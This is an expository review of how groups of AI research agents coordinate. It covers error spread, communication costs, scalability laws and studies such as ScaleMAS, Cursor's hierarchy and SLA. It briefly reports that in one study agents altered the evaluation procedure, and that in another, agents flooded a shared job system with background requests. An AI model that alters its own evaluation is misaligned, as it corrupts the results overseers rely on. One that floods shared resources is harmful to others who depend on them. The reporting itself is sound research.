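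Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout as soon as contradictions with two others identified it as the liar. As the lying rate rose, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell as low as 62 percent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Newer models also closed more of the accuracy gap between trusting every scout and knowing exactly who was lying.

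The result is encouraging, but honest mistakes may be harder to detect than repeated lies. A scout that lies regularly builds a record that gives the listener reason to distrust it. An agent that posts nine correct results and one wrong one has a good record, and the wrong result looks like the others. The test also requires agents to report on the same questions. If a coordinator removes all duplicated work, no contradictions appear, so a group needs some deliberate repetition to notice its errors.

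Anthropic points out that simply making agents more sceptical would reduce the spread of errors but worsen another failure. In its hidden-profile test, groups failed because they gave too little weight to a fact that only one agent knew. An agent needs a way to check a surprising report, so that it does not have to choose between trusting and ignoring it.

### Checks that limit the spread

Running a program is often the best check, because the result does not depend on whether the reviewer finds the claim plausible. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents ARATest, a system for turning research claims into executable tests. The project found two errors in papers, both confirmed by the papers' authors. But AI reviewers, not human experts, checked the specifications behind the tests, and according to the paper, a passing verdict does not certify a claim. If the same model writes both the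 claim and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

Mathematics has a stricter executable check, the proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof. Later agents can then rely on the theorem without trusting the agent that proved it, though someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Most machine-learning claims have no equivalent check, because a proof cannot settle whether a method will work on other data or larger models.

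Independent replication can catch errors that a test of the original code would miss, if the second agent does not repeat the mistake. In the data-filter example, the replicating agent would have to build a new test set from questions that are not in the training data. It should also start from the claim and the raw data, without the first agent's code or conclusions, which could lead it to the same error. Using a different model for the replication would help catch mistakes that copies of the same model share.

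Replicating every result would be wasteful. Suppose a result has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and 50 agents are each about to spend six hours building on it. The expected loss is 5 percent of 300 agent-hours, or 15 agent-hours. A two-hour replication that catches four out of five errors would save 12 agent-hours on average, which makes it well worth running. If only one agent plans to use the result, the same replication still takes two hours but saves only about 15 minutes on average. Groups should therefore concentrate replication on the results that many agents will use.

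Even when a replication is worth running, making all 50 agents wait for it would delay the project by two hours and lose 100 agent-hours, far more than the expected saving. The agents could instead work on something else or start using the result provisionally. If they use it provisionally, the group needs a record of which experiments depend on which results, so that a retraction reaches every affected agent. An agent that copied the result the day before may never see a correction posted only on a forum.

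A coordinator that reviews the agents' work can stop an error before it enters the shared record, as the lower error rates of centralised groups in Google's study suggest. But every agent receives the coordinator's decisions, so if it approves the faulty filter, both the filter and the approval spread. The group would depend less on the coordinator's judgement alone if it had to run the code or obtain a replication before approving an important result.

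Human reviewers are less likely to share a model's blind spots, but they may not keep up with the agents' output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that produced notes, papers, proofs and code within a few weeks. The researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all. Proof checkers and agent reviewers can take over part of this work, but it is not yet known how much, or with what error rate. Until someone has checked a result, the other agents must wait or risk building on a mistake.

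## The cost of communication as the group grows

Agents share claims, clues and corrections in messages, which take time and tokens to read. A larger group writes more messages, and each message has more readers, so agents may spend more of their effort keeping up with each other and less on their own experiments. How fast this overhead grows depends partly on which agents read which messages.

### Who writes and who reads

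Suppose 100 agents each have one finding to report. They could write to each other directly, post on a shared board that all of them read, or report to a coordinator that sends each of them one reply.

| Arrangement | Messages written | Messages read in total | Messages read by the busiest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 9,900 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Shared board | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| One coordinator | 200 | 200 | 100 |

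If n agents message each other directly, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair exchanges two messages. A shared board reduces the writing to n posts, but each agent still reads every other agent's post. If the agents communicate only through a coordinator, there are n links, each carrying two messages. With 100 agents and 500 tokens per message, total reading is 4.95 million tokens with direct messages or a board, and 100,000 with a coordinator.

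The coordinator reduces token use much more than it reduces time, because it has to read 100 reports before it can answer everyone. In the other arrangements, the agents read in parallel, 99 messages each. With 1,000 agents, the coordinator would have to read 500,000 tokens in a single round. It could ask for shorter reports, but these might omit a detail that another agent needs.

*s³* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents to cooperate, notes that as the group grows, incoming messages fill each agent's context while its token allowance stays fixed. Agents that search independently avoid this problem because they can ignore the group's size.

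Smaller discussion groups also reduce how much agents have to read. *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (2026) started two experiments from the same 100 reports on aluminium alloys. Over two rounds of debate, agents in small pods were sent the existing reports far less often than agents that all debated together, yet produced a similar volume of new discussion. If the pods stay the same size, the number of times reports are sent grows only in proportion to the number of agents. However, representatives still have to carry findings between pods, and the paper recommends pods for broad exploration rather than fast results.

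Agents can also choose when to read. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) compares adding messages to an agent's context on arrival with holding them in an inbox until the agent opens it. Without an inbox, agents in many simultaneous conversations had to read a growing history or forget things they needed later. But an agent that opens its inbox late may duplicate work, as happened in the CORAL run.

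### The universal scalability law

In Amdahl's law, the speed-up levels off as the group grows, but it never falls. Gunther's universal scalability law adds a term that can make it fall. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, write it as

C(n) = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

where C(n) is the output of n workers divided by the output of one. For a fixed job, this is the same as the speed-up.

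The parameter α measures contention, the time workers spend waiting for something they can't all use at once, such as a locked file or a busy coordinator. The parameter β measures coherency delay, the time workers spend keeping their copies of shared information consistent. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the share of the work that must be done serially.

The reason for the second term is easier to see in the time the job takes:

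T(n) = T(1) × [1/n + α(n − 1)/n + β(n − 1)]

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives the last part from workers exchanging data in pairs. Each worker has n − 1 others to exchange data with, so each additional worker adds the same amount of time, β × T(1), to the job.

If a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, each additional agent adds one hour of keeping up with the others.

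| Agents | Hours of work and waiting | Hours keeping consistent | Total hours | Output relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 145 | 9 | 154 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 81 | 30 | 111 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 999 | 1,050 | 0.95 |

Output peaks at n = √((1 − α)/β), which is about 31 agents here. A hundred agents produce slightly less than ten agents do, and a thousand produce less than one agent working alone.

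The group size at which output peaks is inversely proportional to the square root of β, so more efficient communication raises it less than proportionally. Cutting β to a tenth of its value moves the peak from 31 agents to 97 and raises the maximum output from 9.0 to 14.4 times that of one agent. To put the peak at 1,000 agents, β would have to be about one millionth. Even then, the output would be only 19.3 times that of one agent, because α alone limits it to 20 times.

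These values are only an illustration. Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, a program that runs web applications, and found α of 0.18 and β of 0.00047, which puts the peak at about 42 users. Gunther also shows that the formula describes a worst case, in which all workers request the shared resource at the same moment. Agents that send requests at different times might do better. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing the law on teams of agents in future work.

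Such a test would need several group sizes, because one measurement can't separate α from β. The coding company Cursor reported that twenty agents had the output of two or three. This result fits α of about 0.37 with β at zero, and it fits β of about 0.018 with α at zero equally well. A hundred agents would produce slightly more than twenty under the first pair of values, but less than one agent under the second.

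### Competition for the same machines

The α term describes an orderly queue in which waiting does not slow the service. Agents may not queue this way. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with background programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

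Sending requests more often may help a single agent, but it helps none of them if every copy does it. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so the run does not show how much output they lost.

A forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this, although Anthropic cautions that it would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. A research laboratory could instead limit each agent's requests and let a scheduler, a program that assigns processors to jobs, decide which experiment runs next. This would stop the flood of requests, but there still wouldn't be enough machines. If 100 agents share ten machines and each experiment needs a whole machine, 90 agents will still be waiting or doing something else.

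### Tokens per agent in groups of up to 32

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the point at which a larger group becomes less efficient. They had groups of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a cinema booking system and a birthday reminder. The model, task descriptions and role prompts stayed the same.

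Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members, or six for cinema booking, and then rose. The average fell at first because more agents were sharing one application. The later rise is consistent with each agent having more to read in a larger group. Total tokens rose as the group grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens for the whole job.

Wu and colleagues could not separate the tokens agents spent on communication from those they spent on work. They also don't report how good the applications were at each group size or how long they took, so β can't be estimated from their curve.

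Wu and colleagues then designed a system in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, so the number of links grows in proportion to the size of the group. On five applications, the system completed an average of 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used about the same number of tokens but took 214.5 seconds, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code. With so few tasks, the small difference in quality could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that linear growth in links does not guarantee linear growth in total cost.

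### ScaleMAS and bounded reading

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that get worse in larger groups. Each agent has more to read. Useful results are harder to find among other agents' partial work, whose quality is unknown. The chance that at least one agent will stall or crash also rises, which can stop a group that depends on that agent. A shared board helps with the last problem, since posts remain after their writer fails, but it doesn't help with the first two.

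ScaleMAS keeps a shared message board but limits how much agents read from it at a time. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it posts a message with the sub-task, the result, a short rationale and references to whatever it built on. Other agents can search the messages by content or open specific ones by address. Either operation returns at most eight messages, so how much an agent reads depends on how often it looks, not on how many others are writing. No agent assigns work or has a special role.

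Search ranks messages by the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, a score for how well the text matches the query and a citation weight. Each citation moves the citation weight 30 percent of the way towards 1, so two in quick succession raise it from 0 to 0.3 and then to about 0.5. All citation weights shrink by 2 percent at every step, so messages the group has stopped citing sink down the list.

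With eight agents, removing the citation weight from the ranking cut accuracy on a web research benchmark from 60.0 to 40.8 percent. Ranking by text alone was no better than putting the matching messages in random order. But citations measure how often a message is used, whether or not it is true, so the faulty data filter from the earlier example would gain weight as agents built on it, while a clue that only one agent had noticed would start at zero.

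#### Results at equal compute

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on web research (BrowseComp-Plus), formal proofs in algebra (FATE), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and a new benchmark, Contradiction Audit. In Contradiction Audit, agents search software documentation for 20 contradictions that the researchers planted. They compared ScaleMAS with independent agents, a debate in which every agent reads all the others' work, a shared context that everyone reads, and a coordinator with sub-agents.

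With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60.0 percent of the web research questions, using about 20 million tokens per question. Sixteen agents with a shared context used a similar number of tokens and answered 26.0 percent. On software repair, four ScaleMAS agents solved 80.0 percent of the problems, using 15.3 million tokens per problem. Independent agents needed eight agents and 28.3 million tokens per problem to match that result. ScaleMAS had a smaller advantage with Claude Sonnet 5. At about 3.5 million tokens per web research question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8 percent, eight debating agents 73.0 percent and four independent agents 72.0 percent.

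When the debating Qwen group grew from two agents to sixteen, its token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while its accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 percent. The number of pairs of agents rose from 1 to 120, but token use rose only about ninefold, roughly in line with the number of agents. One likely reason is that the software regularly condensed each agent's history into a short summary. In this case, reading everything did more to limit the group's possible accuracy gains than to increase its token use.

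#### From eight agents to 128

ScaleMAS improved on every benchmark up to eight agents. Its software repair score then levelled off, as did that of the independent agents, so the model's own ability may have been the limit. Scores on the other three benchmarks kept rising up to sixteen agents, with web research going from 38.1 percent with one agent to 65.3 percent with sixteen. Qi and colleagues tested two of these three with up to 128 agents. On the easier set of proofs, the score levelled off just below 60 percent after sixteen agents. On Contradiction Audit, it rose with every doubling, from 4.1 percent with one agent to 29.4 percent with sixteen and 50.9 percent with 128. The debating groups did best on the proofs with 32 agents and got worse with more.

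On the first three benchmarks, a group succeeds if any member submits a correct answer, so larger groups have more chances. A proof checker can pick out the correct answer in algebra, but in web research someone would have to choose among the group's answers. Groups of independent agents had the same number of chances but scored lower. In groups of four, web research accuracy was 55.1 percent with ScaleMAS, 46.8 percent when each agent could search only its own messages, and 38.0 percent for independent agents with no message store. About half of ScaleMAS's advantage over independent agents therefore came from reading other agents' work.

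The gain in speed was modest. On web research, Qwen agents averaged 304 turns each when working alone and 205 each in a group of eight. If all turns take equally long, the group was about 1.5 times as fast with eight times as many agents, though it was also more accurate. The actual speed-up may be smaller, because a run ends only when the slowest agent finishes.

ScaleMAS also tolerated failed agents. On Contradiction Audit, seven healthy agents and one that always failed scored 19.4 percent, the same as seven healthy agents alone. Under the shared-context system, a group with one failing agent scored below 1 percent. The coordinator system lost more than half its score when each agent had a 20 percent chance of missing any given step.

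### Whether β belongs to the task or the method

Holtman and Gunther classify applications by their contention and coherency parameters. Searching separate texts involves neither contention nor coherency overhead, while updating shared records involves both. On this view, the coherency parameter β depends largely on the task. The Minecraft planning results of Kim and colleagues fit this view, since every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent. The ScaleMAS results are weaker evidence. The same method stopped improving at different group sizes on different benchmarks, but scores can also level off because the remaining problems are too hard.

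Speed also depends on how subtasks are assigned. When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned programming subtasks in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36, compared with 0.88 (slower than one agent) when the agents chose their own. The self-organising teams sent more messages, had more rounds in which an agent finished nothing, and failed a median of 19 tests instead of 4. Assigning work in advance reduced these problems, but agents waited longer for the slowest member of the team.

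The cost also depends on when agents send messages. If agents write one note per finished piece of work, a fixed job produces the same number of notes whatever the size of the group. The time an agent needs to read them all therefore stays the same as the group grows, and the cost behaves like α. If every agent must comment on a shared plan before work starts, each one has n − 1 comments to read, and the cost behaves like β.

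*Agensh* (2026) suggests that β can be very small for some large projects. Its self-organising agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 33.9 percent of the tests, compared with 50.9 percent for 128 agents and 55.1 percent for 1,024. The last 896 agents added little, but they did not lower the score. With the values in the worked example, 1,024 agents would have produced less than one agent. Larger groups also reached 30 percent sooner, at the 90-minute checkpoint with 8 agents, the 60-minute checkpoint with 32 and the 30-minute checkpoint with 128, so sixteen times as many agents took roughly a third of the time.

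Most likely, the task sets a minimum for β and the method determines how far above it a group operates. The minimum depends on how many other agents' results each agent needs. When a group sorts one long list, as in Silo-Bench, any agent may need data from any other, and a limit of eight messages per search would not remove that need. A method can also appear to lower β because its agents read less and miss information. They finish sooner, but some repeat finished work or build on a result that another agent has withdrawn. Measurements of β therefore have to compare groups that reach results of the same quality.

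The best group size for a research project probably changes during the project. While agents test unrelated ideas on small models, they need little from each other. When several ideas succeed and the group has to combine them in one training run, each agent's choices depend on many of the others', so a group size that worked well in the first phase may be too large for the second.

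## Ways of organising research agents and what each recovers

A coordinator, a shared log or a set of fixed roles can recover some of the time and quality that agents lose by working in parallel, but each also uses tokens and can become a bottleneck. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's own account, reports that the company saw both effects when it tried three ways of organising a large group of agents and abandoned two.

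### From equal agents to planners and workers

In Cursor's first system, all agents had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task under a lock and recorded its progress. Agents often held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. Even when the locking worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, so twenty agents produced only as much as two or three.

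Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents tried to claim the parser, the first to write would get it, and the other would have to reread the file and choose again. No agent had to wait for a lock, and a crashed agent no longer blocked the rest. But the agents turned to small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem, and the group worked for long periods without progress.

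The third system has a hierarchy. Planners explore the code and write tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and pushes its changes without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and any new cycle starts afresh. According to Lin, hundreds of workers ran at once and pushed to the same branch with few conflicts.

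Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. If a single integrator needed five minutes per change, it could handle only 12 an hour, so 300 workers that each finished one change an hour would need 25.

Lin gives no measurements of the second and third systems that can be compared with the first. Cursor also changed other things. It found that GPT-5.2 kept to long tasks better than Claude Opus 4.5, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them. The hierarchy may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Some of its agents still ran far too long, and planners did not resume work when their tasks were complete.

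### How the browser looked from outside

Cursor's best-known test of the hierarchy was to build a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that people were sceptical of the announcement, especially when they noticed that the project's automatic checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison compiled the browser and opened Google's homepage and his own site. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign over the search button. He called the result very impressive but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon.

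*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* reports a harsher verdict from Medhurst, a developer whom The Register consulted. He found it impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it "definitely not a good browser engine" and very bloated. He pointed out that two other browser engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines of code each. The article puts Cursor's prototype at three million lines, well above the figure in Lin's post.

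A week later, Willison described a basic browser renderer that one engineer had built with one agent in three days and 20,000 lines of code. He had expected such a project to need many agents and millions of lines. This browser and Cursor's had different features, and he did not score them on the same pages, so the speed-up from using many agents can't be calculated by comparing them. The comparison does show that lines of code are a poor measure of what a large group achieves. Cursor's agents kept a big project going for a week, but nobody knows how long a smaller group would have needed to build a browser of the same quality.

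### Four arrangements and three budgets

Cursor's systems cover only some of the ways to organise research agents. The table compares four common arrangements by the resources each uses and the losses each can reduce, judging by how those losses arise.

| Arrangement | What it costs | Losses it can reduce | Losses it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | No coordination during the work | Reading, waiting and the spread of errors | Duplicated work and findings that do not travel |
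| Agents sharing results | Reading time for every agent | Repetition of finished work | Simultaneous choice of the same idea; errors can spread |
| Agents with assigned roles | Design of the roles, and handoffs between them | Crowding into one favourite idea | Conflicts between changes made in different roles |
| Planners and workers | The planners' tokens, and waits for new tasks | Duplicated and clashing tasks | A planner's mistake can misdirect every worker |

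A comparison of arrangements has to control for tokens (or money), the number of experiments and elapsed time, but it can rarely hold all three equal when the number of agents changes. If a group of four agents and a lone agent each get an hour, the group has about four times the tokens and experiments, so a higher score could come entirely from the additional work. If the lone agent gets four hours instead, both use the same agent-hours, but the group finishes in a quarter of the time. To measure the effect of coordination, researchers have to compare four coordinated agents with four uncoordinated ones on the same budget.

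### Sharing results and clearing old contexts

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared, at equal cost, one agent, four independent agents, and a team of four whose members could see each other's code and scores before every proposal. At three points in each run, the team also "forgot" by discarding every agent's session and all earlier code except the best version, from which all four agents started again. All agents ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each run cost $20, or $40 on the simulated-processor task, where agents rewrite a small program to use fewer clock cycles. The scores are averages of three runs.

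| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Team of four, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Simulated processor, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Small language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

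The team won every task, but unlike the independent agents, it both shared results and forgot. Before it first forgot, when it was only sharing results, it led the independent agents by 13 percent on the puzzle and was slightly behind them on the contest problem.

Another test separates the two effects more clearly. For each arrangement, Tan and colleagues took one run that had stopped improving on the contest problem. They then let every agent make 30 more proposals, either in its old session or after a forget, and repeated each version three times.

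| Starting point | Gain in old sessions | Cost | Gain after forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

In old sessions, the team gained no more than the others. After old contexts were cleared, it gained the most, but it led the independent agents by only 2.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation of its gain was 6.9 points. The evidence for clearing old contexts is therefore stronger than the evidence for sharing, and clearing them also helped the lone agent.

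This may be because agents edited fewer lines and reasoned less as their sessions grew longer, a pattern visible in their logs. On the simulated-processor task, the lone agents produced no new code in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used about two-thirds of their budget. In nearly all of them, the agent only declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent called 1,710 cycles the "practical limit" but later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

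This makes a lone agent in one long session a weak baseline. Four agents that split the same budget have shorter sessions, so they may do better even if working in parallel contributes nothing. A speed-up calculated from this baseline would be too high. A single agent with regular forgetting would have been a fairer baseline, but Tan and colleagues did not run one through the full budget.

Forgetting can also throw away something useful. Zhang and colleagues followed a CORAL run in which four agents were writing a compiler for the programming language Lua. One agent improved how the compiler formatted numbers and left a note, but a version of the code without this feature later took the lead. Sixty attempts after the original improvement, another agent found the note and restored the feature, raising the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. If the team had cleared its records, the note would have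 been gone. Sharing also led to some wasted work, because two more agents then restored the same feature without raising the best score. In Tan and colleagues' runs, however, 32 of the 36 forgets led to a new best version in the next round, so old notes were apparently worth less there than a fresh start.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing without changing how agents managed their contexts. Its system improves a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. Two workers with a common memory progressed faster than two without one, but over three runs of each setup, the scores of the best programs did not differ significantly. The researchers had to exclude some results from the runs without sharing because agents had altered the evaluation procedure. In this case, sharing appears to have saved time more than it improved the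 result.

Two workers matched the lone worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. With so few runs, the more than twofold speed-up may well be luck. Lange and colleagues suggest that workers in larger pools may make similar small improvements, which would again be duplication.

### Roles as starting points and roles in a relay

Giving agents different roles should reduce that crowding. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AREAL-RSI* on the task of speeding up programs that run on graphics processors. In their system, every agent works on the whole task, but each role has its own research direction, background knowledge and procedures. A leader agent selects the roles and passes findings between agents. If one agent reports an unsolved problem, the leader may send it to only one other agent, so that the whole group does not pursue the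 same uncertain diagnosis. The leader may send a finding backed by evidence to every agent that could use it.

The study compared four independent agents, four that shared experience, and four that shared experience and had roles. The table gives the change in the final program's running time relative to independent agents, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra, sharing | GPT-6 Astra, sharing and roles | GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing | GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing and roles |
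|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9% | −10% | +31% | −12% |
| B | −13% | −26% | +13% | −25% |
| C | −16% | −28% | No working program | No working program |
| D | −1% | −2% | −11% | −20% |

Sharing alone helped the stronger model, Astra, on all four tasks but worsened Luna's results on two of three. Groups that also had roles beat both alternatives in all seven cases. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, but this is unlikely to be luck. If the three arrangements were equally good and the cases independent, a given arrangement would win all seven about once in 2,200 tries.

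Unequal budgets are harder to rule out. All three groups had four agents, each allowed an hour on such tasks, but the paper does not report how many tokens or experiments each group used. Zhou and colleagues say they have not measured efficiency at equal compute. The same caution applies to their main result, that the full system's programs achieved 32 to 37 percent higher average speed-ups than a single Codex agent's, because each agent in the group had as much time as the single agent had in total.

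The specialists in Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, worked much more closely together. This study, from March 2026, used a small language model's training code and allowed either five or ten minutes for each training run. It compared three systems:

- A single agent proposed and tested one change per round.
- Three "subagents" each proposed a change in a separate copy of the code. If more than one change improved the score, a coordinator tried to merge them.
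- A team of three specialists, for architecture, optimisation and efficiency, took six turns editing one shared script and then trained it. If the training crashed, an engineer agent tried to repair the script.

The single agent improved at first but soon plateaued. With five-minute training runs, the subagents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists made three. But the subagents could make 150 proposals in those rounds, while the specialists produced 50 joint scripts, one per round. That is roughly one improvement per 21 proposals for the subagents and one per 17 for the specialists. With so few improvements, neither the difference in totals nor the difference in rates is reliable.

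The two systems also failed differently. The subagents kept returning to one setting, the width of a layer, reducing it step by step from 4 to 0.75 times the model's basic width. The specialists made more varied changes and could alter several connected parts at once, such as the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule. But their scripts crashed more often, because each handoff was another chance for an agent to write code that did not fit the rest. Shen and colleagues had already ruled out free conversation between the specialists because it could greatly increase crashes.

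All of these training runs ran one after another on a single graphics processor. The subagents therefore needed up to three times as much training time per round as the specialists, plus time for any merged run, and the study cannot show how much time parallel agents would save. The systems also used different numbers of tokens. The study does show that roles give different results depending on where the agents' work is combined. Zhou and colleagues' agents each kept a working program of their own, whereas one specialist's mistake in a shared script could waste the whole round.

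### An advisor that assigns every experiment

Zhang and colleagues' system, SLA ("stateless language agents"), is a hierarchy of one advisor and, by default, three workers. Before each round, ordinary software summarises past experiments for the advisor. The summary separates ideas that ran correctly without improving the score from attempts that crashed, since a crash does not show that the idea was bad. The advisor then assigns each worker an experiment. A worker gets three attempts, each in a fresh session where it sees only the task, its assignment, its own code and feedback on its previous attempt.

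Zhang and colleagues gave four systems a billion tokens each on the simulated-processor task, with GPT-5.5 as the model and three runs per system. SLA reached an average of 1,112 cycles. SwarmResearch, whose coordinator is told not to assign specific ideas, reached 1,276. CORAL, which leaves the choice to its agents, reached 1,350, and EvoX, which evolves programs along with its search strategy, reached 1,343. SLA matched SwarmResearch's final average after 68 million tokens.

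On four large programming tasks, SLA trailed the strongest competitor at a quarter of the token budget but led at the full budget. Each system ran only once per task, but the ranking reversed on all four, which suggests that a short test can favour an arrangement that does worse over a longer run.

The advisor used only 0.2 to 0.5 percent of all tokens and accounted for at most 2.3 percent of the money spent on models. SwarmResearch's coordinator used 8 to 11 percent of the tokens, largely because it kept one growing conversation. In the simulated-processor run, the coordinator read about 99,000 tokens per call on average.

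Workers did worse without assignments, and also when they could read the full record and one another's code. On the simulated-processor task, this access made results worse by 5 to 11 cycles in short continuations of 100 million tokens, and by 224 cycles in a full run of a billion tokens. The larger figure comes from a single run, but it fits Tan and colleagues' finding that accumulated history makes agents less productive. The workers still benefited from each other's discoveries, because the advisor could start one worker from another's improved code.

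Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of workers while keeping the token budget fixed. The software scores below are averages over the four programming tasks.

| Workers | Simulated processor, cycles | Hours | Software, average score | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

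On the simulated-processor task, one worker scored almost the same as fifteen and better than CORAL's four agents. SLA's advantage in quality on this task must therefore come mainly from its fresh contexts and its advisor. The additional workers made the run faster, with fifteen using up the budget 6.6 times as fast as one. Going from seven workers to fifteen shortened the run by only about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the gain was not larger, though some workers presumably waited for others at the end of each round.

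The 6.6 speed-up is only approximate, because a run may reach its best score well before it uses its last token. At a quarter of the budget, fifteen workers were at 1,325 cycles, compared with 1,151 for one worker, so up to that point they had worked faster but produced a worse result. The software scores varied too erratically to show a best group size. On one task, they were 14.8 with one worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with fifteen. The study matched the groups by tokens used rather than by experiments run, and its cost estimates leave out the computers that ran the experiments.

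### Choosing an arrangement for a research task

Independent agents work well when the research ideas are unrelated, each experiment is short, and an automatic test can pick the best result. They still need different starting points, but they lose little by not communicating unless someone needs to combine their results.

When each experiment builds on earlier ones, as in the repeated improvement of one program, agents need some way to pass on what works. Having every agent read everything works poorly over a long run. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an advisor that read a summary and gave each worker a distinct experiment did better and used almost no extra tokens. Assigning roles can serve a similar purpose if each agent can test its work separately.

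Changes that only work together are better given to one agent, or to a few specialists that are allowed more failed runs. A new architecture may need a new learning-rate schedule, for example, and agents that test the two separately could wrongly reject both. Google's comparison of arrangements is consistent with this, since groups did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the previous one. A hierarchy of planners and workers seems the natural choice for a large program with many separable parts, but the main evidence for it at scale is Cursor's own report.

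All the controlled studies here used automatically scored tasks. Most compared groups of two to four agents, and the largest group had fifteen workers. In other systems, including ScaleMAS, groups of more than a hundred agents have kept improving on some search and programming tasks, but those tests did not compare these arrangements on machine-learning research.

A larger hierarchy would need more layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the advisor's job among several advisors, each with part of the research record. If one agent can direct 15 others, 1,000 workers need 67 advisors, the advisors need five coordinators, and the coordinators need one agent above them. A finding would then pass through five agents on its way between workers in distant branches. If each of the five kept an important detail 90 percent of the time, the detail would arrive 59 percent of the time.

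## Work that thousands of agents can share with little loss

A thousand agents need layers of coordinators only if they depend on each other's findings. When each agent can finish its part alone, the group needs little more than a common instruction and a way to collect the answers. Two biology projects from 2026 show how large such a group can become.

### One clinical trial per agent

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system organised like a drug company. An agent called the Chief Scientific Officer divides a question among specialist agents and combines their answers. The Stanford researchers wanted to know which properties of a drug's target (the molecule the drug acts on) are associated with success in clinical trials. Their data covered 55,984 trials, but the outcomes were scattered across registries, journals, company announcements and regulators'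 documents.

The system started 37,075 agents and gave each one a single trial. According to Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), each agent first checked the official registry, then looked for a published paper if the registry had no result, and then searched more widely. It had to decide whether the trial had met its goal, collect the side effects and record everything in a fixed format. The agents finished in about six hours. The researchers estimate that one agent would have needed about 1,839 hours, or more than 76 days, so running them in parallel was about 306 times faster.

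The speed-up of only 306 from 37,075 agents probably doesn't reflect a large coordination loss. The estimate is equivalent to about three minutes per trial, so if all the agents had run at once, most would have finished within minutes. The six-hour duration suggests that only about 306 were running at a time, with new ones starting as others finished. If so, the speed-up was limited by how many agents the team could run at once, and coordination caused almost no loss. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the agents slowed each other down, for example by querying the same registry. If the 1,839 hours are the sum of the agents' running times, they include any such delays.

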